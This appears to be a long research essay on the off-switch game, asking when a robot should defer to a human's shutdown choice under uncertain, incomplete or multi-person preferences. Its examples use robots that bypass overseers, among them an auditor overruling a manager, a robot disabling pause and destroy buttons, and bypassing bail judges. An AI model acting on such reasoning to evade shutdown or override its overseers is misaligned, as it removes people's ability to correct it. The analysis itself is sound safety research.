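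Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change whether the robot should defer. When the human sometimes errs, that choice depends on how gains compare with losses. In Neth's example, with an error rate of 2 per cent, the robot should defer if the average gain is less than about 5.4 times the average loss, and act if it is more. The designer only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 5.4.

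### Whether an approximate utility would do

A defender of the theorem could accept that people's utilities are ill-defined and reply that an approximation is enough. Engineers often use imprecise measurements, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues require only that the human act at least roughly according to a utility function.

Suppose the robot uses a payoff U, and every defensible payoff is within d of U in every case. Replacing U with any of these payoffs changes the average after each answer by at most d. So if E[U | off] ≤ −d and E[U | on] ≥ d, the evidence condition holds for all of them, and the robot can defer without deciding which is right.

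In Russell's hotel example, if Harriet answers according to the sign of U, the average payoff is −20 when she chooses "off" and 30 when she lets the robot proceed. Deferring is therefore justified even if the payoff is uncertain by up to 20 units in either direction, a fifth of the whole range. In Neth's example, where payoffs run from −10 to 90, the average after "off" is only −5, so the margin is 5 units. If Harriet also errs 1 per cent of the time, the margin falls to about 0.8. The reply therefore works well for a robot that has a lot to learn from the human, but badly for one that is already confident.

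It also assumes that the defensible figures are close together. That may be true of a person who can't say whether a hotel is worth 25 or 30 to her, and perhaps even of the poetry reading, where the average valuations were −$4.46 and −$1.13. That difference changed many students' answers, but for a typical student neither answer would have mattered much. Bob's two valuations, however, are 200 apart, and for a hotel with a score of 60, the sensible explanation and its mirror image differ by 120. In both cases, neither figure approximates the other, and their average, zero, is far from both.

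Designers can't always solve this problem by making the robot more uncertain. If Harriet is rational, a wider spread of possible payoffs gives Robbie more incentive to ask her. That incentive weakens if Robbie doubts whether her choices indicate the payoff or its opposite, and it disappears when q is one half. A designer who adds uncertainty without distinguishing between the two kinds could weaken the robot's reason to defer.

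Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise matching the robot's uncertainty to the evidence, which works when there is a true payoff that the evidence bears on. If the facts about Harriet leave q open, or don't determine which of Bob's preferences counts, no level of uncertainty is accurate. The designer has to supply the missing standard before the robot can treat a shutdown as evidence about the payoff.

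## Several utilities with no agreed trade-off

Harriet may have only part of a standard for comparing her options. She may know how a hotel would affect her comfort and her career, but have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally. If she valued the hotel and staying at home equally, the offer of a free breakfast would make her choose the hotel, but it probably wouldn't if she were torn between comfort and career.

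### Checking every weight at once

Let U₁ be the action's value for Harriet's comfort and U₂ its value for her career, with being off counting as zero for both. If comfort has weight w, between 0 and 1, the combined payoff is wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so

E[wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂ | off] = w·E[U₁ | off] + (1 − w)·E[U₂ | off]

and the same is true after "on". If both averages on the right are zero or less, no choice of w can make the left side positive. So if the evidence condition holds for each utility separately, it holds for every mixture of them, and the robot can defer without anyone choosing the weights. The same argument works for any number of utilities. If designers agree only that w lies within some range, they need to check only the two ends of that range.

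The condition can easily hold for one utility and fail for the other. Suppose Robbie's belief about comfort is uniform between −8 and 12, and Harriet answers "off" exactly when comfort is negative. Comfort then averages −4 after "off" and 6 after "on", so it meets the condition. The hotel's value for her career is unrelated to comfort and averages 1 after either answer, so it fails the condition after "off". If comfort has weight w and career value has weight 1 − w, the combined payoff averages 1 + 5w after "on", which is always positive, and 1 − 5w after "off", which is zero or less only if w is at least 0.2.

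| Weight on comfort (w) | Average payoff after "off" | Acting directly | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Robbie's designers don't need to know w exactly, only whether it is at least 0.2. If nothing settles even that, the theorem gives no answer. Judging each move by its least favourable weight would make Robbie book without asking, since that is worth at least 1 and deferring might be worth only 0.6. (A similar rule made the robot with imprecise beliefs avoid asking.)

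The threshold of 0.2 also depends on the units. If designers counted every career benefit as ten times larger, it would rise to about 0.71. Checking each utility separately avoids this problem, because changing the units of a utility doesn't change the sign of its average.

Harriet might take both utilities into account when she answers, but this doesn't always help. Suppose Robbie's beliefs about comfort and career are bell-shaped and centered on zero, with the same spread, and Harriet refuses when a weighted average of the two, with weight t on comfort, is negative. If the two utilities are unrelated, the evidence condition holds for both, whatever t is. But comfort may often come at the expense of career. If the correlation between them is −0.8, the condition holds for both only when t is between about 0.44 and 0.56. Outside that range, a refusal raises Robbie's estimate of whichever utility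 she gives less weight.

### Forced choices that look like mistakes

A person without fixed weights still has to answer when a robot asks her. Benavoli and colleagues model this in their December 2025 paper. When forced to choose between options she can't compare, their human combines her two utilities using a weight that varies at random from one choice to the next. The weight follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean t and a parameter s that is larger when the weight varies less. Their Lemma 4 gives the probability of each choice when s is large. For a shutdown choice, it becomes

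P(on) ≈ Φ((tU₁ + (1 − t)U₂) / (τ|U₁ − U₂|)), where τ² = t(1 − t)/s

The proof replaces the Beta distribution with a normal one and calculates how often the random weight favours "on". The result resembles the formula for someone who sees a single payoff with random error, but the apparent error is larger when the two utilities conflict.

Suppose t is 0.5 and s is 25, so that τ is 0.1. One action is worth 5 for comfort and −4 for career, or (5, −4), and another is worth (0.6, 0.4). With equal weights, both have a combined payoff of 0.5. Harriet approves the first about 71 per cent of the time and the second almost always. A robot that assumes she has a single utility, with equal weights, will treat her refusals of the first action as mistakes. If it is sure that the first action is worth 0.5, it will calculate that deferring is worth 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.36, and act directly instead. But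 refusing an action that would lower her career payoff by 4 is a mistake only if equal weights are correct.

Benavoli and colleagues apply the lemma to language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between two answers, usually without letting them say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues call this "flawed from the start". The lemma supports the narrower criticism that a model with a single utility and constant noise will misrepresent such choices. A model that allowed for more inconsistency where utilities conflict could do better, but only with enough repeated or similar choices to reveal the pattern.

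The paper's remedy is to let people choose both options. In one illustration, a simulated person with two utilities faced options worth (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), and chose both. From 100 such choices, a learning algorithm recovered two utilities that would produce the same choices. The choices show how options rank on each utility, but not by how much they differ. The robot may still need the sizes of those differences to calculate the averages in the evidence condition.

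### Why "never dominated" is weaker than "optimal"

Benavoli and colleagues extend the off-switch game to incomplete preferences by replacing the single payoff with a list of numbers, one for each utility. If the robot defers, the human lets the action run only if she finds it better than the status quo, so she refuses whenever she is torn. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one. The paper also considers a stricter rule, which keeps only options that are best on at least one utility.

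Proposition 5 of the paper states that deferring to a rational human is "never dominated". Benavoli and colleagues call this "essentially equivalent" to their result for a single utility, where deferring to a rational human is always optimal. But an optimal option must be at least as good as every alternative, while an option is undominated as long as no alternative is clearly better. The two are equivalent for a single utility, but when there are several, many options can be undominated at once.

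Suppose Robbie is certain that an action is worth (5, −1). Harriet is torn and would refuse, so deferring is worth (0, 0). The proposition is correct that deferring is undominated, but disabling the switch is undominated too, so Robbie's payoff gives him no reason to prefer deferring. According to the paper, a robot facing incomparable options stays undecided and takes no action. That may be a sensible default, but the designer has to supply it, along with the lexical priority that the paper later gives to shutdown instructions.

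### Which sense of dominance survives

Deferring can even be dominated when the robot is uncertain. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth (5, −1) or (−1, 5) for Harriet's comfort and career, and she can see which. Neither outcome improves both over the status quo, so she refuses in both cases and deferring is worth (0, 0). Acting directly is worth (2, 2) on average, which is better for both. The combined payoff also averages 2 for every weight w, compared with 0 for deferring, so both of the paper's rules for choosing between options would make Robbie bypass her.

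The problem remains under the bell-shaped beliefs that the paper assumes. If U₁ and U₂ are independent and normal, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, deferring to the same Harriet is worth about 0.91 on each utility, while acting directly is worth 1.

The appendix's proof for an uncertain robot applies Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, to each utility separately. The inequality applies to the single-utility game because taking the larger of two numbers, as a rational human does for the robot, is a convex function. Applying it to comfort and career separately would give (5, 0) in one case and (0, 5) in the other, for an average of (2.5, 2.5). But Harriet can't produce those payoffs with any choice, because she would have to let the action run for her comfort and stop it for her career. The proof therefore covers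 a different payoff from the one in the game.

Proposition 5 holds if dominance means being better in every possible case, rather than on average. Harriet blocks an action only when it doesn't dominate the status quo, so in the cases she blocks, acting directly doesn't dominate deferring. In the example, neither (5, −1) nor (−1, 5) dominates (0, 0). The appendix correctly uses this case-by-case comparison for a robot that already knows the utilities. But an uncertain robot in this model chooses by expected payoff, which averages over the cases.

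Benavoli and colleagues had made the same claim in their April 2025 paper, but their proof covers only cases where one option dominates the other. In those cases, a rational human chooses the option that is better for every utility, so deferring is optimal, not merely undominated. Such cases require no trade-off between the utilities, so the proof does not cover the example above.

This Harriet approves only actions that are good for both comfort and career, so deferring to her is never worse than switching off. Compared with acting directly, deferring adds −P(off)·E[Uᵢ | off] to the expected value of each utility Uᵢ. By the evidence condition, deferring is optimal if the actions she refuses average zero or less on both utilities. If they average more than zero on both, acting directly dominates deferring. If they average more than zero on one and less than zero on the other, deferring lowers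 the first utility and raises the second, and the robot's payoff doesn't specify how to weigh them.

Incomparable options are also an exception to Proposition 5's claim that deferring is always dominated if the robot knows the utilities and the human makes random errors. If Harriet approves an action worth (5, −1) half the time, deferring is worth (2.5, −0.5). Deferring is then better for her career than acting and better for her comfort than switching off, so neither move dominates it. The stricter rule would still exclude deferring, because it isn't the best move for either utility.

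Whether Harriet refuses or approves an action when she is torn, a robot can have a belief under which asking her makes both utilities worse. If she refused only actions that were bad for both comfort and career, deferring in the bell-shaped example would be worth about 1.01 on each utility, slightly more than acting directly. But if an action were equally likely to be worth (1, −5) or (−5, 1), she would approve it in both cases, for an average of (−2, −2), and switching off would be better than deferring on both utilities.

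### Objectives that leave comparisons open

Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should have objectives that leave some comparisons uncertain. He starts from population ethics, where philosophers have shown that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies certain sets of plausible principles. Together, the principles produce a cycle, such as A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Learning the objective from people doesn't solve this if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people supervising the system also find these principles plausible.

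One alternative is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must be left open. If only the comparison between A and C were open, A would still be better than B and B better than C, so A would have to be better than C.

The other option is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the principles in a cycle of n, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be 1/n or more. With three principles, for example, there is always at least one that the system is at most two-thirds confident of satisfying, however much it learns.

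An agent that can't rank its options might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a clearly better action. Eckersley considers none of these ideal. If the agent can estimate how likely each action is to be best, one suggested rule is to take the likeliest if its probability exceeds the next one's by a fixed margin, and otherwise to ask a human. The robot would then ask even if the human answered by tossing a coin. The rule doesn't need the evidence condition, because the robot asks on the designer's instructions and not because asking raises its expected payoff.

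Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others probably threaten "a wide range of objectives". Harriet could fall under this exception if she refuses whenever she is torn. In the example with (5, −1) and (−1, 5), her veto leaves the robot worse off by 2 on both utilities. The robot's uncertainty would not protect her even if no evidence could remove it, for the reason given in the debate over fully updated deference.

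### Several people sharing one switch

The two utilities can also belong to two people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) introduced games in which one robot serves several people with different rewards. The robot's designer has to choose a welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, to combine these rewards into a single payoff.

How the robot weighs people's rewards against each other can determine whether it should defer. Suppose an action will give either Harriet 5 and her colleague Omar −1 or the reverse, with equal probability, and either person can stop it. Each expects to gain 2, so both would agree in advance to let the robot act. Once they know which case they are in, whoever would lose 1 presses the switch, and both get 0. A robot that maximises the sum of their rewards should therefore act without asking, because acting yields 4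 and asking yields 0. A robot that maximises the lowest reward should ask, because acting would leave one of them with −1.

The off-switch theorem holds in full when the robot's payoff is the lowest reward anyone receives. If each person refuses exactly when she would lose, and anyone can press the switch, the action is stopped exactly when the lowest reward is negative, so the group behaves like a single rational human whose utility is the lowest reward. The units don't matter, because only the signs of the rewards determine who refuses. The same payoff would give the robot a reason to defer to one person who refuses whenever she is torn. But it lets a tiny loss on one utility outweigh any gain on the others, and people who are torn may not think that way. The robot also has to find the lowest reward in each case before averaging. If it averaged each person's reward across cases first, the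 lowest average would be 2, and it would act without asking.

For a robot that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, the value of deferring to the group depends heavily on how the group decides. In the table, each person's payoff is independent and uniform between −40 and 60, as in Russell's hotel example, and everyone votes honestly. Acting directly is worth an average of 10 per person.

| Who decides | Deferring, average per person | Δ per person |
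|---|---|---|
| One person, for herself only | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| Two people, either can stop the action | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Three people, any of them can stop it | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Three people, by majority | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| Three people, one decides for everyone | 10.0 | 0.0 |

When each of three people has a veto, a blocked action would have been worth 4.5 to each of them on average. All three expect to be better off if the robot doesn't ask, so deferring isn't justified under any weighting. When one person decides for everyone, she expects 18 and the other two expect 6 each. Deferring is then justified only if she gets at least a third of the total weight.

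People with different interests may also have reasons to mislead the robot. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a single human has no incentive to deceive a robot that serves her, but expect deception to become a problem when the robot serves several people. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. They apply Gibbard's theorem, a result about voting, to robots that learn from human demonstrations. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstrations, a straightforward mechanism without randomness must either have only two possible outcomes or let one person choose the outcome.

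An off switch has two outcomes, so it can avoid this problem. Under majority rule or individual vetoes, nobody can gain by voting dishonestly on a single fixed proposal. But if the robot also uses the votes to choose later proposals, there are more than two outcomes, and a voter may gain by being dishonest.

Votes also leave out how much people stand to gain or lose. If an action would give one person 10 and take 2 from each of two others, a majority would refuse it although it adds 6 in total. Asking everyone for an amount wouldn't solve this if the robot added up the answers. People who would gain do best to report the largest gain allowed, and people who would lose do best to report the largest loss, so the sum would be equivalent to a majority vote. Comparing different people's gains also requires a common unit. In one of their models, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's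 rewards from the available options add up to one.

Someone could also mislead a robot through her behaviour. In a simulation on a small grid, two people each demonstrated a route, and the robot inferred a single reward function from both. One person valued three features at 0.9, 1 and 0. Her best demonstration was the route she really preferred when the other person cared only about the feature she valued at 0.9, but she could do better by demonstrating a different route when the other person cared only about the feature she didn't value.

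People have less reason to mislead the robot when the demonstration itself matters to them. In a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, people first work for their own rewards while the robot watches. If they earn a large enough share of the total reward this way, their work reveals their preferences. A dishonest shutdown vote can also hurt the voter, because it may block an action she wants or allow one she doesn't. But she risks only the payoff of that one action, which may be small compared with what she could gain if the robot relies on her vote in many later decisions.

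## Weaker standards that a shutdown could be evidence about

If nobody can say what Harriet's utility is, or how to weigh it against Omar's, a designer can still give the robot a different quantity, V, as its payoff. The evidence condition applies to any quantity that has an expected value, so it applies to this substitute standard too. With being off again counted as zero, the robot can defer if V averages zero or less after "off" and zero or more after "on".

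Some choices of V satisfy this too easily. If V is −1 whenever Harriet says "off" and 1 whenever she says "on", the condition holds by definition, but her answer is no longer evidence about anything else. Four questions help in judging a proposed standard:

- Can the designer say what V is without mentioning the shutdown choice?
- Does "off" lower the robot's estimate of V to zero or below?
- Who decides how bad it is to stop a good action compared with letting a bad one through?
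- Would people want a robot that maximised V?

### Considered judgement

Harriet's considered judgement is the value she would put on an action after thinking it over with good information, enough time and no pressure. Her quick answer to Robbie can differ from that judgement, so the answer can be evidence about it. This standard suits someone who has no preference until a robot asks for one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Harriet may have reasons for and against a hotel before she has any preference about it, and there may be a fact about what she would conclude from those reasons.

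Suppose her considered value for the hotel is uniform between −40 and 60, but her quick answer depends on Robbie's wording. An encouraging question makes every hotel seem worth 20 more to her, and a discouraging one makes it seem worth 20 less. She gives opposite answers to the two wordings for 40 per cent of hotels, about as large an effect as in the poetry experiment. But deferring to her is worth 16 on average with either wording, compared with 10 for booking without asking. Her answer is still good evidence about her considered judgement, because the wording changes it only for hotels she values within 20 of zero.

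This assumes that reflection removes the effect of the wording. Simon's finding that shifts in preference faded within a week gives that some support, but reflection could also preserve the effect. Suppose that, on reflection, Harriet would value each hotel d higher if she started from the encouraging question and d lower if she started from the discouraging one. Both of her possible judgements then justify deferring, whichever question Robbie asks, only if d is at most 10. If d is 20, the hotels she refuses after the discouraging question are worth 10 on average by the more favourable judgement. Bob, whom a feed can turn into a conspiracy theorist, might reach completely different conclusions if he reflected after his conversion rather than before it.

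Harriet's own reflection settles how much a wasted booking matters compared with a missed one. But the designers decide what counts as good reflection, including how long it lasts, what she reads and whom she talks to, and those decisions may determine what she concludes.

The best argument for considered judgement is that people already use it when they say they made a mistake. Researchers can also check it for actions that never happened, by asking people to reconsider a sample of their refusals when they have time to think. The main objection is that the robot must usually predict reflection that never takes place, and the better it predicts, the less it gains from the human's quick answer. If Robbie could predict only whether Harriet would end up valuing the hotel above or below 10, he would gain nothing by deferring with either wording, and in half of all cases he would lose 3. He would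 then overrule her answer based on his prediction of what she would later think.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet the normative standards of its social role instead of people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A narrow tool would follow criteria specific to its task, while a general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant. They think a single reward function suits only narrow tasks, in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

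Some role norms are about the shutdown choice itself, such as a norm that assistants stop on request. This makes obedience part of the payoff, so the choice of "off" affects the payoff as well as being evidence about it. Other norms don't depend on the choice. For example, a travel assistant shouldn't exceed the client's budget, hide a commission or book an unsafe hotel, whatever the client says when asked.

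Harriet's refusals may be only weak evidence that a booking breaks these norms. Suppose 10 per cent of Robbie's proposals break one in a way he can't detect. Harriet refuses 80 per cent of those and, as a matter of taste, 20 per cent of the rest. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach from 10 to 31 per cent. Robbie should defer to her, rather than book without asking, only if a breach is at least 2.25 times as bad as a booking within the norms is good.

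Many norms only forbid things. If V reflects only prohibitions, with −1 for a breach and zero for every other booking, Robbie does best to switch himself off, because doing nothing never breaks a rule. Deferring has an expected payoff of −0.02, since Harriet approves a fifth of the bad bookings. To make deferring worthwhile, the norms must also give some value to useful work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the stakeholders negotiate how much.

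If the norms of a role define the robot's payoff, the human's choice of "off" can even be evidence for the action. For example, a robot might audit a company's accounts under a manager who can stop it from filing a report. Its payoff is defined by the norms of a good auditor, who files accurate reports. If the manager mostly stops the accurate ones because they expose her, each refusal raises the expected value of filing. The robot then has a reason to bypass her, and many people would approve.

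Role norms are public, they can protect people like Omar who don't control the switch, and they don't require Harriet to have a utility function. But people dispute them, and they change over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common methods of training language models on people's preferences fix the training signal when developers collect the data, so a deployed model keeps optimising for the preferences recorded then, even as its users and the world change. A robot relying on outdated norms would treat a refusal that reflects a new norm as an error.

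### A harm threshold

A designer might give up on measuring how good an action is and consider only whether it does serious harm. Let the action be worth b if it is harmless and −c if it is harmful. After "off", its expected value is b × P(no harm | off) − c × P(harm | off). This is zero or less, and deferring is at least as good as acting directly, when

P(harm | off) ≥ b / (b + c)

Deferring is at least as good as switching off when P(harm | on) is no higher than the same threshold. If harm is as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, but if harm is 99 times as bad, it falls to 1 per cent. In Neth's hotel example the threshold is 90 per cent, so a refusal that made the hotel 84 per cent likely to be bad wasn't enough.

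Designers don't need exact values for b and c. Suppose 5 per cent of a robot's proposals are harmful, and compare Harriet with a more cautious overseer.

| | Harriet | More cautious overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless actions refused | 10% | 30% |
| Probability of harm after "off" | 26.9% | 13.6% |
| Probability of harm after "on" | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Deferring is best if c/b is between | 2.7 and 57 | 6.3 and 133 |

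The robot should defer to Harriet whenever the harm is between 2.7 and 57 times as large as the benefit. Below that range, the robot should act without asking. Above it, the robot should neither act nor ask, because she might approve a harmful action. The cautious overseer's refusals are weaker evidence of harm, but her approvals are stronger evidence of safety. For both people, the top of the range is 21 times the bottom, however common harm is. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, the range shrinks to a single point.

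The best argument for a harm threshold is that setting it often takes only a rough idea of c/b. People who can't say what a trip is worth may still agree that an injury is more than three times as bad as a missed trip. The main objection is that choosing b and c requires the value judgement that the threshold was supposed to avoid. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm, and in Bob's case that is the whole dispute. A robot with this payoff would also be indifferent between harmless actions that Harriet likes and harmless ones that she can't stand.

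People who face such trade-offs at work resolve them very differently. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, model a bail judge as releasing a defendant if the perceived risk of misconduct is below a personal threshold, which reflects how the judge weighs the harm of misconduct against the benefit of release. In the city they studied, judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent, although all worked under the same law.

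An overseer's threshold can also shift. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. If Robbie's proposal or an approaching election can shift an overseer's threshold, the same answer is stronger evidence of harm at some times than at others.

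### Being able to reach whatever goals one has

Another approach is to protect Harriet's ability to pursue any goal she might have, without relying on any belief about which goal is hers. A robot is non-obstructive if turning it on leaves her at least as able to reach each possible goal as she would be without it. Acting without deferring to her obstructs every goal that the action would set back. Switching off obstructs no goal but also helps with none. If Harriet is rational, she approves the action exactly when it suits whatever goal she has, so deferring obstructs no goal and helps with every goal that the action would advance.

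A payoff has to be a number, but non-obstruction is a test that a robot passes or fails. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a numerical measure of a person's power. For each goal she might have, the robot estimates the probability that she would achieve it if she pursued it, taking her mistakes into account. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1, such as 2, adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit of power, and someone who can choose between four has two bits. Squaring favours reliable options over gambles. The robot neither learns nor guesses her actual goal. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because preferences change and because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, behaviour doesn't identify them.

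With this payoff, the robot keeps the switch for a different reason. V doesn't depend on which goal Harriet has, so her "off" isn't evidence about V. The switch raises V because it lets her choose. If Robbie books without asking, or switches himself off, only one outcome is possible, and she has zero bits of power over the booking. If he defers and she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the sum is 2(1 − ε)², which is greater than 1 as long as ε is below about 29 per cent. In Neth's example, a robot whose payoff was her utility stopped deferring when her error rate reached 1.2 per cent, because it was already confident that she would like the hotel. That confidence has no effect when the payoff is only her power.

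Such a robot can also check whether her orders are mistaken. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, the human gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the robot does best to ask for confirmation twice before obeying. This raises the chance that she gets what she wanted from 90 to almost 99 per cent, after a small deduction for the delay.

The reason to keep a switch is weaker if the robot is very useful. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. A person's power, before taking the logarithm, is roughly the number of goals she can reach. She can reach 100 goals with the robot running and x without it. Each working button adds one more, since pausing or destroying the robot might itself be one of her goals. In their numerical example, the robot expects her to choose a pause 1 per cent of the time and to have a 1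 per cent chance of destroying it at each step. Its payoff at each step is −1 divided by her power, and it discounts the future by 1 per cent per step.

They conclude that the robot would disable both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, and would otherwise keep the pause button. But their formula leaves out the chance that she destroys the robot while it is running, which makes leaving both buttons on look much better than it is. With that chance included, the robot should disable both buttons whenever x is below about 49. For each policy, the table shows the constant number of reachable goals that the robot would consider equally good.

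| Goals she can reach without the robot (x) | Both buttons disabled | Only pause enabled | Both enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 93.4 | 18.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 98.8 | 46.3 |
| 60 | 100 | 100.3 | 75.5 |
| 90 | 100 | 100.9 | 95.6 |

A robot that more than doubles what Harriet can do would therefore disable her pause button, even though she would use it only 1 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham accept that a robot might disable the pause button if it considers itself very empowering, but treat this as unusual. The robot would disable the destroy button more readily because that button's effect is permanent. If she were ten times less likely to use it, the robot would leave both buttons on once x reached about 92.

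The designers set the trade-off when they list the possible goals. Suppose they count three types of hotel room as separate goals, and Harriet can choose between them after Robbie books. Booking without asking then leaves her three goals to choose from, and deferring leaves her four. Robbie should now defer only if she errs less than about 13 per cent of the time, down from 29 per cent, even though nothing about Harriet or the hotel has changed.

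People can also gain power at each other's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines assistants that increase one user's power and can reduce a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham add up everyone's power in a way that favours equality. By their formula, if one person loses her last two-way choice, no gain for a single other person who already has at least one bit of power can make up for it, but large enough gains for two or more such people can.

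The best argument for this payoff is that it gives the robot a reason to keep people in control even if their utility is ill-defined or the robot could predict what they want. In all five training runs in a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham's robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The simulation didn't include a switch, however. The main objection is that more power doesn't always bring more wellbeing. The payoff can lead the robot to give people false beliefs about each other if that helps them reach more goals, or to withhold something they might harm themselves with. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases total human power.

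### Measured outcomes

A designer could instead judge shutdown decisions by a result that someone already records, such as arrests or hospital admissions. The records would show how approved actions turned out, which indicates whether deferring is better than switching off. But a refused action has no outcome to record, and whether deferring is better than acting directly depends only on the expected payoff of refused actions, E[V | off].

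Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the decision-maker saw information missing from the records. In those cases, the data can only narrow the answer to a range for the loss functions the paper considers. To get a single answer, researchers have to assume that the missing outcomes are like the observed ones among cases with the same recorded features.

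One way to find out how many refused actions would have been harmful is to ignore a random sample of refusals, but then the switch doesn't always work. Another is to compare overseers. Suppose one overseer approves every action, and 20 per cent turn out to be harmful. A second approves 80 per cent, and 15 per cent of those are harmful. If chance decides who oversees which action, both face the same mix, so 40 per cent of the actions the second overseer refuses would have been harmful, because 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20.

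Angelova and colleagues used this idea to study 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and the judge made the decision. Judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The outcome was misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Detained defendants can do neither, so their outcomes are missing. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on how many detained defendants would have misbehaved if released.

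To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues used the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases within each shift. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for defendants below different risk-score cutoffs, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but is stricter comes out equal to it, so the comparison measures skill at predicting misconduct and not the judge's view of the trade-off.

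They estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than releasing the same number of defendants at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. Weighting misconduct by its cost to society hardly changed the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the missing half of the evidence condition. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, of whom 15.9 per cent misbehaved, and the trend implies a rate of 14.7 per cent if everyone had been released. The detained defendants would then have had a misconduct rate of about 9 per cent. This estimate is very uncertain, because a one-point error in the 14.7 per cent figure changes it by about six points. If it is right, no values of b and c could justify deferring to these judges as a group, because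 detentions are worthwhile only if the threshold b/(b + c) is at most 9 per cent, and releases only if it is at least 16 per cent.

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, so a designer couldn't pick them out by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Former police officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges, but experience and political affiliation didn't predict skill.

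Bail suits this kind of measurement unusually well because judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges may pursue several aims, so a departure from the algorithm's advice may reflect a different aim rather than a mistake. It can also reflect bias. The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes a sentencing study in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether judges departed from the advice.

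Human discretion did much better in a trial with child protection workers, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Teams of about five had a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. For a randomly selected part of the 4,681 cases, they could consult an algorithm's score for the risk that the child would later go into foster care. Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent without increasing the number of investigations, although the workers didn't simply follow the score. They seem to have used it to concentrate on information it left out, such as recent changes in the family, and on whether an investigation would help.

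Hospital records covered children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so Grimon and Mills had outcome data for both groups. They still couldn't observe what the algorithm would have done alone, because a trial of that was legally and practically impossible. They conclude from two indirect estimates that workers with the algorithm probably did better than the algorithm would have done by itself. The workers also chose whether to consult the score, whereas a person with an off switch responds to a plan the robot has already made.

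The two studies suggest that whether "off" predicts a bad outcome depends on who gives the answer and what she knows that the robot doesn't. The best argument for using a measured outcome is that this prediction can then be tested. But a robot with such a payoff would have good reason to bypass most of the bail judges, and whether people should want that depends on how much the measure leaves out. A robot that counted only misconduct would detain everyone. In child protection, the algorithm's designers chose to predict foster care partly because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's records. A robot with that prediction as its payoff would have treated some of the workers' best decisions as errors.

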